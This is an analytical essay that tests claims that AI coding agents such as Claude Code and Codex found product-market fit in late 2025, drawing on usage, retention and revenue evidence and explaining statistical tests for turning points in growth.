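# Did AI products reach product-market fit in late 2025? Testing the claim against usage and revenue data

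## What is said to have happened to AI adoption in late 2025?

In the winter of 2025–26, many software developers, and then technology industry analysts, came to think that AI products had passed a turning point. They usually placed it in November 2025 and were usually thinking of coding agents, which are programs that do programming work with little supervision. Some concluded that the companies behind these agents, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, had found product-market fit, meaning that customers wanted the product enough to keep using it and paying for it without being pushed.

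Most people who make the claim speak of an "inflection point", meaning that something began to grow faster and kept doing so. The term has a different meaning in mathematics, where it is the point at which a curve changes the direction in which it bends. "Turning point" is a plainer name for a lasting rise in the growth rate of a series.

### Coding agents, tokens and prices

A coding agent combines a large language model with a "harness". The model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. The harness is an ordinary program that lets the model act on a computer. When a programmer asks for a bug to be fixed, for example, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running the project's tests. The harness performs the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This loop repeats until the job is done or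 the programmer steps in. Anthropic introduced its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's equivalent is Codex. The same loop works on spreadsheets and documents, as O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, point out in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*.

Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and AI companies bill by the token. They charge a higher rate for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it takes in. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost developers $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens at its release, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 that scores 54 on ARC-AGI-2* (2025). At those rates, an agent that takes in two million tokens over an afternoon and writes 100,000 would cost $4.90, with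 $3.50 for input and $1.40 for output, before any discounts for repeated text. A short exchange with a chatbot costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents. Agents use many more tokens because the model takes in the files, test results and job history again at each round.

Individuals mostly pay a flat monthly subscription of $20 for the basic plans and $100 or $200 for heavier use. Software firms that build on a model pay by the token, which is called API pricing (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). Larger companies sign enterprise contracts, often for a year, which may combine a fee per employee with a charge for tokens. The same work can cost very different amounts under these plans. Simon Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that thirty days of his own coding-agent use would have cost $2,180 at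 API prices, while his two subscriptions cost him $200. Willison is a programmer who co-created the web framework Django, and much of the November story developed on his weblog.

Businesses began to lose that kind of discount in late 2025, which makes a turning point harder to date. Anthropic's enterprise seats had included enough use for a typical working day. The company then switched to charging $20 per seat per month plus API prices for whatever the staff used. A spokesperson said the change came in November 2025, though existing customers moved to the new pricing only when they renewed. OpenAI moved Codex to token prices in April 2026. A customer's bill could therefore jump in these months without its programmers doing anything differently.

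### Who made the claim

On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that two new models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, felt like an inflection point. He wrote that models improve incrementally, but that occasionally one "tips across an invisible capability line" and can solve many harder coding problems. His claim was more careful than some that followed. On his account, the models had improved by an ordinary amount, but what programmers could do with them had jumped.

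Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a job has twenty steps, any one mistake spoils the result, and the steps succeed or fail independently. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 36 percent of such jobs correctly. At 99 percent per step, it completes 82 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they fit Willison's later remark in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that agents went "from often-work to mostly-work". He credited reinforcement learning, which both companies had used for most of 2025 to train their models by rewarding code that passed an automatic check.

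Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reached much the same view on 6 January. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quoted him as calling the November and December releases "the tipping point where AI got really good at generating code". He was a little more tentative in the text reposted in The Pixel Pioneers' *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026), where he wrote that the releases "seem like" the tipping point.

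The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote enthusiastically about Claude Code in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, a newsletter essay of January 2026, and compared the experience to trying ChatGPT for the first time. But the improvement he felt seemed to arrive at least some weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. He suspected a small change to the product, and he allowed that the gain might be "real (or perceived)".

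SemiAnalysis took the claim furthest. On 5 February, O'Laughlin and colleagues argued that Claude Code was the turning point for AI agents in general, citing its share of published code, among other things. They called programming a "beachhead" from which agents would move into the work of more than a billion information workers. They also forecast "exceptional revenue growth for Anthropic in 2026". Their firm sells the financial model behind that forecast, which is a reason to treat it with some caution but not to dismiss it.

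Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is perhaps the most telling witness because he changed his mind in public. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he called the hype around coding agents exaggerated. By late January he was writing that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" around December. A month later he said agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with what he called a number of asterisks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

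Willison gathers many more such conversions under a tag on his weblog. They include those of Paul Ford, a former head of a software consultancy, who wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code had suddenly got much better in November, and Chris Ashworth, a maker of theatre software who had distrusted the technology for two years. The collection shows that the experience was common among experienced programmers, but not how common, since people who tried the new models and were unimpressed had less reason to write about it. Martin Fowler, a well-known author on software design, was still endorsing the date on 1 May in *November Inflection* (2026).

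### November or December?

Accounts differ on which OpenAI model was involved. Willison's January post placed GPT-5.2 in November, and Fowler repeated this in May, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. OpenAI's November releases were GPT-5.1, on the 12th, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for coding agents, on the 19th. Willison has since cited these models instead, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* and elsewhere.

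| Author | Written | When the change came | Models or products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | 4 January 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Orosz | 6 January 2026 | November and December | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | January 2026 | Some weeks after 24 November | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 |
| Karpathy, quoted by Willison | February 2026 | December | Coding agents in general |
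| Fowler | 1 May 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Willison | 27 September 2026 | November | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 |

This may have been a slip of memory on Willison's part. But Peter Steinberger, a programmer whom LeadDev quotes, thought the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 was "massive", which would put the change for Codex users in mid-December. The fair reading is that the change happened sometime between mid-November and early January. Monthly data is barely fine enough to separate dates within that window, and quarterly data is too coarse.

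On 24 November 2026, a year after the release of Opus 4.5, Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, listed the coding agents of November 2025 as the first of three inflection points. He dated the second to June and July 2026, when he saw from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that a model with a clear goal and the right tools could reach that goal by brute force. He dated the third to September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that people enjoy. He had not decided whether Fable 5.2 marked a fourth. All of these concern what models can do, but in May he had also named April 2026 as an inflection point in revenue.

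This weakens the case for November as a singular event. If someone sees AI cross a new threshold of usefulness every few months, the underlying improvement may be fast but steady. Repeated thresholds also make the claim harder to test, because a rise in use after June 2026 could be due more to the Fable models than to anything that happened the previous autumn.

### Three claims in one

People who say that AI "took off" in late 2025 tend to mix claims about its ability, its use and its business. Each claim could be true without the others, and testing them requires different data.

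Tests that both older and newer models take can show whether the models became able to do more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite its finding that this length was doubling every four to seven months. If ability rose faster than usual in November, that month's models should be above the trend set by earlier models. If they are on the trend, Willison's claim could still be true, since he never said the models improved by more than usual. His claim needs evidence that jobs which used to fail now succeed, and controlled trials of programmers at work would come closer to providing that than a benchmark score.

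Customer counts and surveys of firms measure the adoption rate, the share who use a product at all. Token volumes and records of published code better indicate how heavily they use it. The two don't always rise together, because a programmer who moves from a chatbot to an agent may multiply the tokens consumed without adding a user.

Whether the products became a sound business depends on revenue, how many customers stay, how much they go on to spend, and what it costs to serve them. None of these can be determined from heavy use alone. Willison paid $200 for tokens that would have cost $2,180 at API prices, but those prices include any margin the companies charge, so we can't tell from them how much his use cost the companies.

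The three claims suggest an order of events. According to Willison's dates, the models improved in November, programmers tried them over the holidays and started using them at work in January, and this began to affect revenue in April. If revenue growth sped up well before November, it would need another explanation.

### The doubters

Some programmers on discussion forums think the change was mostly social. They say language models had been writing usable production code for a couple of years, and in late 2025 it became respectable for engineers to admit relying on them. Others who had built coding tools in early 2024 reply that the models of that time struggled with anything that wasn't trivial. Usage and billing data can partly settle the disagreement. If engineers had only become more candid, survey numbers would rise while token volumes and billing records stayed about the same. If usage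 and billing rose too, candour alone can't explain the change, although a tool that becomes respectable will also attract real users.

Part of the January excitement may also have come from people discovering what agents could already do. Fowler and Willison, both enthusiasts, note that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to play with the new models. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that users had also learned to handle the models better and had better tools around them. Willison admits that he got carried away over the holidays and has since quietly retired quite a few of the projects he began then.

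In *Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 post, the programmer James Bennett objects that enthusiasts announce a revolutionary leap with every new model. He argues that they must have been wrong each previous time, or they would not need to announce another leap, so there is little reason to believe them now. This is a good reason to discount their testimony, but it doesn't quite prove them wrong, because several real leaps can follow one another, as Willison now says they did. Bennett's other argument is stronger. He cites an old rule of thumb from the computer scientist Fred Brooks that five-sixths of the time on a software task goes on things other than writing code. If so, cutting the coding time to zero makes the whole job only 1.2 times as fast. Agents also plan and test, so the limit may be higher, but a large gain in writing code could still mean a modest gain for the company paying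 for them.

Early converts may also go back to their old way of working. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport reports that most of the 300-odd developers he surveyed that winter described moving from writing code to instructing agents. One senior engineer told him in January that a task that used to take a week now took two days. Later in 2026, the same engineer wrote that features he had built with Claude Code had twice crashed his company's product, that his boss had threatened to fire him, and that he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand. This is only one engineer's account, but product-market fit depends on customers staying, and testimony from January can't show whether they did.

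The financial doubters dispute only the business claim. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*, a May 2026 column by Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation, treats the growth story as a pitch to investors before a stock market listing. Brannon relies mainly on Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year. It was reportedly $30 billion, while the company's total revenue through the end of 2025 was closer to $5 billion. He adds that a fairly small group of large customers supplies much of the revenue, and that the company owes vast sums for computing capacity to firms that could build rival products. Any company growing fast enough will show such a gap between its current pace and its past sales, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The points about customers and costs are harder to dismiss, and outsiders in May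 had no audited accounts to check them against. Willison, who thought the business claim was right, said at the time that the listing documents would show how real it was. Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November 2026, as Willison noted the next day.

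## What does product-market fit mean, and what would count against it?

"Product-market fit" is a venture capitalists' term for what separates young companies that take off from those that don't. Marc Andreessen, who later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, popularized it in a blog post. *Product/Market Fit* (Andreessen, 2007) defines it as "being in a good market with a product that can satisfy that market". He thought the market mattered more than the product or the team, because if enough people badly want something, they will buy the first version that basically works, and even a brilliant team will fail if nobody wants its product.

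Andreessen credited the idea to Andy Rachleff, formerly of the investment firm Benchmark Capital. According to *12 Things About Product-Market Fit* (Griffin, 2017), Rachleff named the concept and based it on how Don Valentine, the founder of Sequoia, chose investments. Rachleff's version is easier to test than Andreessen's. A company guesses what to build, who will care and what business model will get them to buy, and it has fit when the guess is right. He looked for exponential growth without any marketing, since that requires customers to recommend the product to each other. He also warned that founders mistake growth in flattering statistics for fit, and he trusted purchases more than surveys.

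Andreessen thought a company could feel when it had product-market fit. Customers buy the product as fast as the company can make it, or usage grows as fast as the company can add servers. Money piles up, the company hires salespeople as fast as it can, and reporters and investment bankers seek it out. Most of these signs also appear in an investment boom, whether or not the product is any good. His reasoning is also somewhat circular. He says product-market fit is almost always the cause of a startup's success, and then asks "what else could it possibly be?" If success is the proof of fit, no evidence could count against the claim that fit causes success.

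He also asks the reader to assume that the company can make money at scale, with each customer bringing in more than they cost to acquire. That may have been reasonable for web software in 2007, which cost little to run for each additional user. But every answer from an AI model uses expensive computing, so this assumption is one of the main points in dispute for AI companies.

### Surveys and retention curves

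Sean Ellis, who worked on early growth at Dropbox, proposed a numerical test for product-market fit in Startup Marketing's *The Startup Pyramid*. He asked users how they would feel if they could no longer use a product, and set the minimum for fit at 40 percent answering "very disappointed". He had compared nearly 100 startups and found that those struggling to grow were always below 40 percent, while most of those growing strongly were above it. He called the threshold "a bit arbitrary".

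The best-known use of the test is by Rahul Vohra, founder of the email company Superhuman. *How Superhuman Built an Engine to Find Product Market Fit* reports that only 22 percent of the users he surveyed in 2017 would have been very disappointed to lose the product. He then counted only the kinds of people who had given that answer, such as founders and managers, and the score rose to about 33 percent without any change to the product. After nine months of work on what these people wanted, it reached 58 percent. For comparison, 51 percent of 731 Slack users gave the same answer in a 2015 survey.

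A company can therefore raise its score by choosing whom to count. Vohra, following Ellis's advice, surveyed only people who had used the product at least twice in the past two weeks, which leaves out people who had already given up on it. Vohra thinks about 40 responses are enough for a rough reading, but a score of 40 percent from 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Kromatic's *Product Market Fit Survey* concludes that a low score probably means a product lacks fit, while a high one doesn't guarantee it. Coding agents pose another problem, because the programmer who would miss the product is often not the person paying for it.

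A retention curve avoids some of these problems because it is based on what people do. It shows what share of a cohort, a group of customers who started in the same period, is still active after one month, two months and so on. If the curve flattens out above zero, some people have found a lasting use for the product. If it keeps falling towards zero, nearly all of the cohort eventually leaves, and the company has to keep finding new customers to replace them.

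The total number of users can hide this difference. Suppose two hypothetical products each sign up 1,000 people in their first month, and sign-ups then grow by 20 percent a month. The sticky product keeps 60 percent of each cohort after one month, 40 percent after two and 30 percent from the third month on. The leaky one loses a quarter of its remaining users every month.

| Month | Left of the first 1,000, sticky | Left of the first 1,000, leaky | All users, sticky | All users, leaky |
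|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 422 | 3,372 | 3,905 |
| 6 | 300 | 178 | 6,919 | 7,666 |
| 12 | 300 | 32 | 23,638 | 23,723 |
| 18, if sign-ups stop after month 12 | 300 | 6 | 14,549 | 4,222 |

After a year the two products have almost the same number of users and are growing at almost the same rate, because most users of both signed up recently. The leaky product even looks better for the first few months, which is about how long programmers had been using the new agents when they wrote their enthusiastic posts of January and February 2026. The difference in totals becomes obvious only when sign-ups slow.

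Retention in the first few months is especially misleading for AI products. Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), in *Retention Is All You Need*, describe a surge of "AI tourists" who pay for a month or two out of curiosity and then leave. They found that retention curves most often begin to flatten around the third month, and they suggest measuring from there. Both are partners at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and leaving out the early departures does make retention look higher. But they also warn that high retention among customers on annual contracts may mean little, because those customers can't easily leave. A company that signed a one-year deal in November 2025 had its first real chance to leave in November 2026. Until then, how much its staff used the product was better evidence than retention.

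### Willison's argument

Willison's case for fit, made on 27 May 2026, starts with the end of discounts for large customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just released models that cost more to use than their earlier ones. He took this as a sign that they believed customers would pay.

He then explained why popularity had not been enough. In February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or 5.6 percent. Willison estimated that covering $1 trillion of infrastructure would take one to two billion subscribers paying $10 to $20 a month for four years. At $200 a month, which he thought companies would pay for each user of a coding agent, it would take about 100 million users. These figures are based on revenue rather than profit, so the real requirement is higher, but they show why a much smaller number of well-paid professionals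 could matter more than ChatGPT's many users.

As further evidence, he counted 703 open jobs at OpenAI and classed 229 of them, about a third, as enterprise sales and support. At Anthropic, he classed 105 of 390 that way. Hiring for these roles matches one of Andreessen's signs of fit almost exactly. But job listings show what a company expects to sell, and companies without fit also hire salespeople, which Ellis warned startups against.

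To the objection that ChatGPT already had fit in early 2023, when it became the fastest-growing consumer app in history, Willison answered that it wasn't making any actual money then. His standard is stricter than Andreessen's, which treats soaring usage as a sign of fit and assumes profitability. Much of the disagreement over when AI found fit may come from this difference. If heavy use is enough, ChatGPT had fit years before the November models, but if customers must also pay a price that covers the costs, coding agents are the better candidate, and we need financial data to tell whether they qualify.

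Willison seems to agree, since he left the question for the companies' listing documents to settle. He was right that audited numbers are a better test than anything in his essay, but he didn't say which numbers would have changed his mind.

### What Uber and Microsoft show

By May, people were citing two stories as evidence that companies were turning against coding agents. Uber had used up its annual AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Angelo (2026) reported in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* that Microsoft had begun cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences about six months after the rollout and moving its engineers to its own GitHub Copilot CLI. Willison thought both stories supported his view. He cited the advice that a customer hearing your price should "suck air through their teeth and then say yes".

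It is hard to see what a customer could have done that would count against his claim. He treats overspending as support because it shows demand, and cancelling as support because it shows the price is high enough to hurt. But the advice has two parts, and Microsoft's cancellation seems to fit only the first.

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that 60 percent of firms like Uber would exceed their budget if coding agents had product-market fit, and that 50 percent would if managers were merely pushing staff to use them. Someone who started at even odds should become about 55 percent confident of fit on hearing the Uber story. If a firm like Microsoft cancels 20 percent of the time with fit and 25 percent of the time without it, hearing that story too should lower their confidence to 49 percent. These numbers are invented,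 and someone could argue for others, but only odd ones would make both stories strong evidence of fit.

Managers may have been pushing employees to use AI. *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, relays reports that Uber encouraged staff to use as much AI as they could and ranked them on leaderboards. Amazon also had a usage leaderboard but scrapped it, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). People in the industry use the word "tokenmaxxing" for using as many tokens as possible on the assumption that more use brings more value. When an employer rewards use for its own sake, a large bill is weak evidence that the product is useful.

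Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, raised that doubt on a podcast. He said he had asked his engineering leaders how many shelved projects had gone ahead now that Claude Code accounted for 25 percent of the company's code commits (saved changes to its programs). "That link is not there yet, right?" he said. He conceded that "maybe implicitly there's more that is getting shipped", but found it very hard to connect the statistic to 25 percent more useful features for customers. Without that connection, he said, "that trade becomes harder to justify".

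Willison first quoted this without the final remark, which he added two days later at Madison Mills's suggestion. He thought the comments had little significance, and he was right that headlines had exaggerated them. Macdonald never said the agents were useless or that Uber would stop paying. Still, his doubt is more serious than a complaint about price. A company can keep buying a product for a year or two because it believes in it, but it will probably cut back if it never finds the benefit.

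Uber's response to overspending its budget is better evidence than the overspending itself. It capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month for each coding tool, with exceptions on request. That still allowed substantial use. Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, would have spent about $1,200 a month on Claude Code at full prices, which is below the cap. In August, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that tokenmaxxing was coming to an end (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending*).

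Use still kept growing. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending had been stable since April. Uber sent simpler tasks to cheaper models, limited the length of sessions and showed engineers the cost of each session. By then, agents were responsible for more than 70 percent of the code changes its staff submitted. These are Uber's own figures, and they don't separate growth before the cap from growth after it. But if employees had been using agents only to climb a leaderboard, we would expect use to fall once the company started tracking costs, and there is no sign that it did.

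This is less reassuring for the companies selling the models, because a customer can want coding agents more than ever and still spend no more on them, or spend the money with a competitor. Uber's case is therefore decent evidence that coding agents as a category have found product-market fit, but much weaker evidence about any one seller's revenue.

In October, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* described the two companies as among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers. According to Kanchwala's summary in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, Microsoft had cut a planned $1 billion a year of spending on Anthropic's technology by a third, and the number of Claude Code users at Meta had fallen from about 60,000 to 30,000. Both companies have their own tools to promote, so these cuts are weaker evidence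 about ordinary customers than cancellations by a bank or a retailer would be. They still count against Anthropic's hold on its customers, although Microsoft's reduced plan leaves roughly $670 million a year, a large amount to spend on a product it is trying to give up.

### Fit can be lost

Rachleff believed that once a company has fit, even a better or cheaper rival will struggle to dislodge it. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, disagreed. In *The Revenge of the Fat Guy*, Horowitz (2010) recalls that their company Loudcloud, which sold computing services over the internet, booked $12 million in contracts within four months of its founding. After a company called Exodus went bankrupt in September 2001, customers stopped buying such services from firms that might not survive. Loudcloud lost its market even though its product hadn't got worse, and it had to rebuild itself around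 different software.

AI companies face this risk more than most because their products and the alternatives change quickly. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that a leading model stays ahead for about 41 days and that the price of a given level of ability falls roughly tenfold a year. If so, a customer who only needs last year's level of ability must use ten times as much of it to keep the seller's revenue the same. Tunguz, a venture investor, also finds that AI models retain customers over the first few months better than mobile games but worse than social networks.

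The products that agents replaced have fared worse. In *'AI-first product building is unforgiving', says Satya Nadella*, Constantin (2026) reports the Microsoft chief executive's claim that the code editor faded within six months of Claude Code. Code editors had product-market fit for decades, and many programmers still keep one open all day, so "faded" is probably too strong. But if a new kind of tool can displace an old one that quickly, another could do the same to Claude Code.

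a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* gives a reason to expect some customers to stay. Developers try each new model and mostly move on, it argues, but when a model is the first to solve a problem they have long had, they tend to settle. This comes from Andreessen Horowitz again, but it does make a useful prediction. If the November models were the first to make coding agents reliable, customers who arrived that winter should stay longer than those who came before.

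### Predictions that can fail

A fair test requires setting thresholds before looking at the results. Published benchmarks exist for retention. Gross revenue retention is the share of a group of customers' earlier spending that remains after a year, ignoring increases, and net revenue retention includes the increases. If customers who spent $100 last year cancel $20 of it and those who stay add $30, gross retention is 80 percent and net retention is 110 percent. Net retention can therefore be high even when many customers leave.

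Poyar's *The AI Churn Wave* compared about 3,500 software companies in 2025, including about 200 built around AI. The typical AI company had gross retention of 40 percent and net retention of 48 percent, compared with 82 percent net retention for business software. AI products costing more than $250 a month did much better, with gross retention of 70 percent and net retention of 85 percent, while those under $50 had 23 and 32 percent. Coding agents sold to companies belong with the expensive products, so higher retention than the typical AI company would be weak evidence of product-market fit.

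The other thresholds below are judgement calls. One reference point for the spread of customers is an August 2025 report, cited by Willison, that two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue, or 30 percent. The last row tests the broader claim that agents will spread through office work. Coding agents could still have found fit among programmers even if that claim failed. A pass on price or costs has to last at least two quarters because fit can be lost.

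| Prediction | Indicator | Threshold | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay | Spending after a year by customers who joined from November 2025 on | At least 70 percent gross retention and 100 percent net | Curious customers try agents and leave, while new sign-ups hide the losses |
| They pay full price | Token use by the same customers after discounts and usage targets end | Falls by less than a quarter over two quarters | Discounts or pressure from managers created the demand |
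| Demand is widespread | Share of revenue from the ten largest customers | Below 25 percent, with revenue from the rest still growing | A few technology companies are experimenting on a huge scale |
| Revenue covers costs | Revenue minus the cost of running the models, free users included | Above zero for two quarters in a row | Companies are selling computing for less than it costs them |
| Use spreads beyond software | Share of spending on agents that comes from work other than programming | At least a third by the end of 2026 | Agents fit programming and little else |

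## How can a turning point be told apart from steady exponential growth?

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve that has been getting steeper begins to flatten, or the reverse. The second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, switches sign there. An exponential curve has no inflection point. If y = a × exp(gt), with a and g positive, the second derivative is g² × y, which is always positive, so the curve keeps getting steeper.

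Adoption can't stay exponential, because a product eventually runs out of new people to reach. The simplest curve that allows for this is the logistic, y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))), where y is the number of users and K is the ceiling. While y is small, it grows almost exponentially at the rate r. Its slope, r × y × (1 − y/K), peaks at the date t0, when y is half of K. This is the inflection point, after which growth slows. If coding agents had reached an inflection point in this sense in November 2025, they would have gained fewer users every month since, which is roughly the opposite of what people mean by the term.

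### The bend that moves

Suppose a company's revenue starts at $10 million a quarter and doubles every quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Rise since last quarter | Natural logarithm of revenue | Rise in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 2.30 | |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 3.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 4.38 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 160 | 80 | 5.08 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 320 | 160 | 5.77 | 0.69 |
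| 7 | 640 | 320 | 6.46 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 640 | 7.15 | 0.69 |

On a chart with a linear scale, the vertical axis has to reach 160 at the end of the fifth quarter. The first two quarters look almost flat, and the line seems to turn upwards around the third or fourth. Three quarters later, the axis has to reach 1,280. The fifth quarter is now only an eighth of the way up, and the line seems to turn upwards in the sixth or seventh. Because the figure doubles every quarter, the latest quarter always brings in more than all the earlier ones combined, so growth seems to have taken off recently whenever someone looks at the chart.

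On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of that line is the log growth rate, which is the logarithm of one figure minus that of the figure before it. Companies often disclose revenue at irregular dates, so dividing this difference by the number of months between the two figures makes the rates comparable.

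There was a turning point if the log growth rate rose and stayed higher, for example from 0.69 a quarter (doubling) to 1.10 (tripling). A sudden jump in revenue followed by growth at the old rate doesn't count, because it shifts the line on the logarithmic chart upward without changing its slope.

Adoption rates need one more adjustment because they can't exceed 100 percent. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), which covers how new sources of electricity spread, points out that a market share plotted on a logarithmic scale bends as it nears saturation, even when the underlying process hasn't changed. Charting the ratio of users to non-users avoids this problem, because that ratio grows exponentially along the whole of a logistic curve. If the ratio doubles every year from 0.1, the share of users goes from 9 percent to 17, 29 and 44 percent. The log growth rate of the share falls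 from 0.61 to 0.44, which could be mistaken for a slowdown.

### Tests for a break

A structural break is a date after which a series follows a different trend. Six invented log growth rates for a coding agent's revenue can show how statisticians test for one.

| Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a change at a date fixed in advance. When one average is fitted to all six rates, the squared errors add up to 0.04375. Fitting separate averages before and after the start of 2026 (0.30 and 0.45) reduces that sum to 0.01. To test whether the drop is larger than chance would explain, *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) gives the formula F = ((S − S1 − S2)/k) / ((S1 + S2)/(n − 2k)). S is the sum of squared errors for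 the whole series, S1 and S2 are the sums for the two parts, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of quantities fitted to each part (here, one). F comes to 13.5. If nothing had changed and the noise followed a normal distribution, F would exceed 7.7 only 5 percent of the time, so the change is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

But the 5 percent significance level holds only if the break date was chosen before looking at the data. A break at the start of the fourth quarter of 2025 gives an F of 8.7, which also passes, while one at the start of the second quarter of 2026 gives 2.5, which doesn't. Someone who could choose the date after seeing these results would naturally report the largest F, 13.5.

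The Quandt-Andrews test allows for this choice of date. It takes the largest F statistic across all the candidate dates and compares it with a higher critical value, because the largest of many results tends to be high even when there is no break. For a change in one quantity in a long series, Zivot gives a 5 percent critical value of 3.84 for a date fixed in advance and 8.85 for one found by searching. Researchers usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of dates, because a break there would leave too few observations on one side.

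Willison's list of three inflection points in twelve months suggests there may have been several breaks. The usual methods for finding multiple breaks are those of Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) describes a version that finds one break, splits the series there and tests each part again, with less data for each further test.

Tests for a break can be unreliable even on long series. Hansen searched for a break in quarterly US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a result at least this strong would have a 0.8 percent chance of occurring if nothing had changed. But the standard critical values behind that figure assume a very long series. When Hansen simulated series like this one without a break, the p-value rose to 0.106. The best estimate of the break date was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90 percent confidence interval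 of about three years around it, and another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which doesn't contain the estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar problem with data on AI ability. In simulations with moderate noise, its method usually detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months. In simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. If the odds of an acceleration were even beforehand, a detection by such a method should therefore raise the probability to at most 72 percent.

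### Six growth rates are very few

*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports that a common software package for a related test requires at least 20 observations, which would be five years of quarterly data. Claude Code is less than two years old, so its revenue could provide at most six quarterly growth rates by early December 2026.

For such a short series, a permutation test is a better choice. It doesn't assume that the noise has any particular shape, and *A toolbox of permutation tests for structural change* (Zeileis and Hothorn, 2013) shows that permutation can clearly improve a break test's ability to find real changes in small samples. If nothing changed at the start of 2026, any three of the six growth rates were equally likely to come last. There are 20 ways to choose three rates out of six. For each one, the test calculates how far the average of the chosen three exceeds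 the average of the others. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the one actually observed. In the invented series, the last three rates are also the three highest, so only the actual arrangement gives a difference that large, and the p-value is 1 in 20.

This p-value of 1 in 20 is the lowest that a one-sided test can give with three rates on each side, so it would be the same if growth after the break had been ten times as fast. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large falls, can't go below 1 in 10. With two rates on each side the one-sided minimum is 1 in 6, and with four it is 1 in 70. A longer history helps even if the recent period stays short, because nine rates before the break and three after can give 1 in 220. A whole company's revenue is therefore easier to test than a new product's. The Chow test gives a two-sided p-value of about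 0.02 for the same six rates, but it assumes normally distributed noise, and six observations are too few to check that.

A permutation test can also allow for an unknown turning-point date. *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (2026) shuffles the series many times, finds the largest statistic over all dates in each shuffled copy, and compares the largest statistic in the original series with those.

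Monthly figures would give three times as many observations, but less than three times as much information. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) explains that a permutation test that simply shuffles the data is exact when every order is equally likely. If strong months tend to follow strong months, high growth rates bunch together even without a turning point, and the test finds too many turning points. Mistakes in the figures have a different effect. If a newspaper overstates a company's revenue for March, growth looks too high in March and too low in April.

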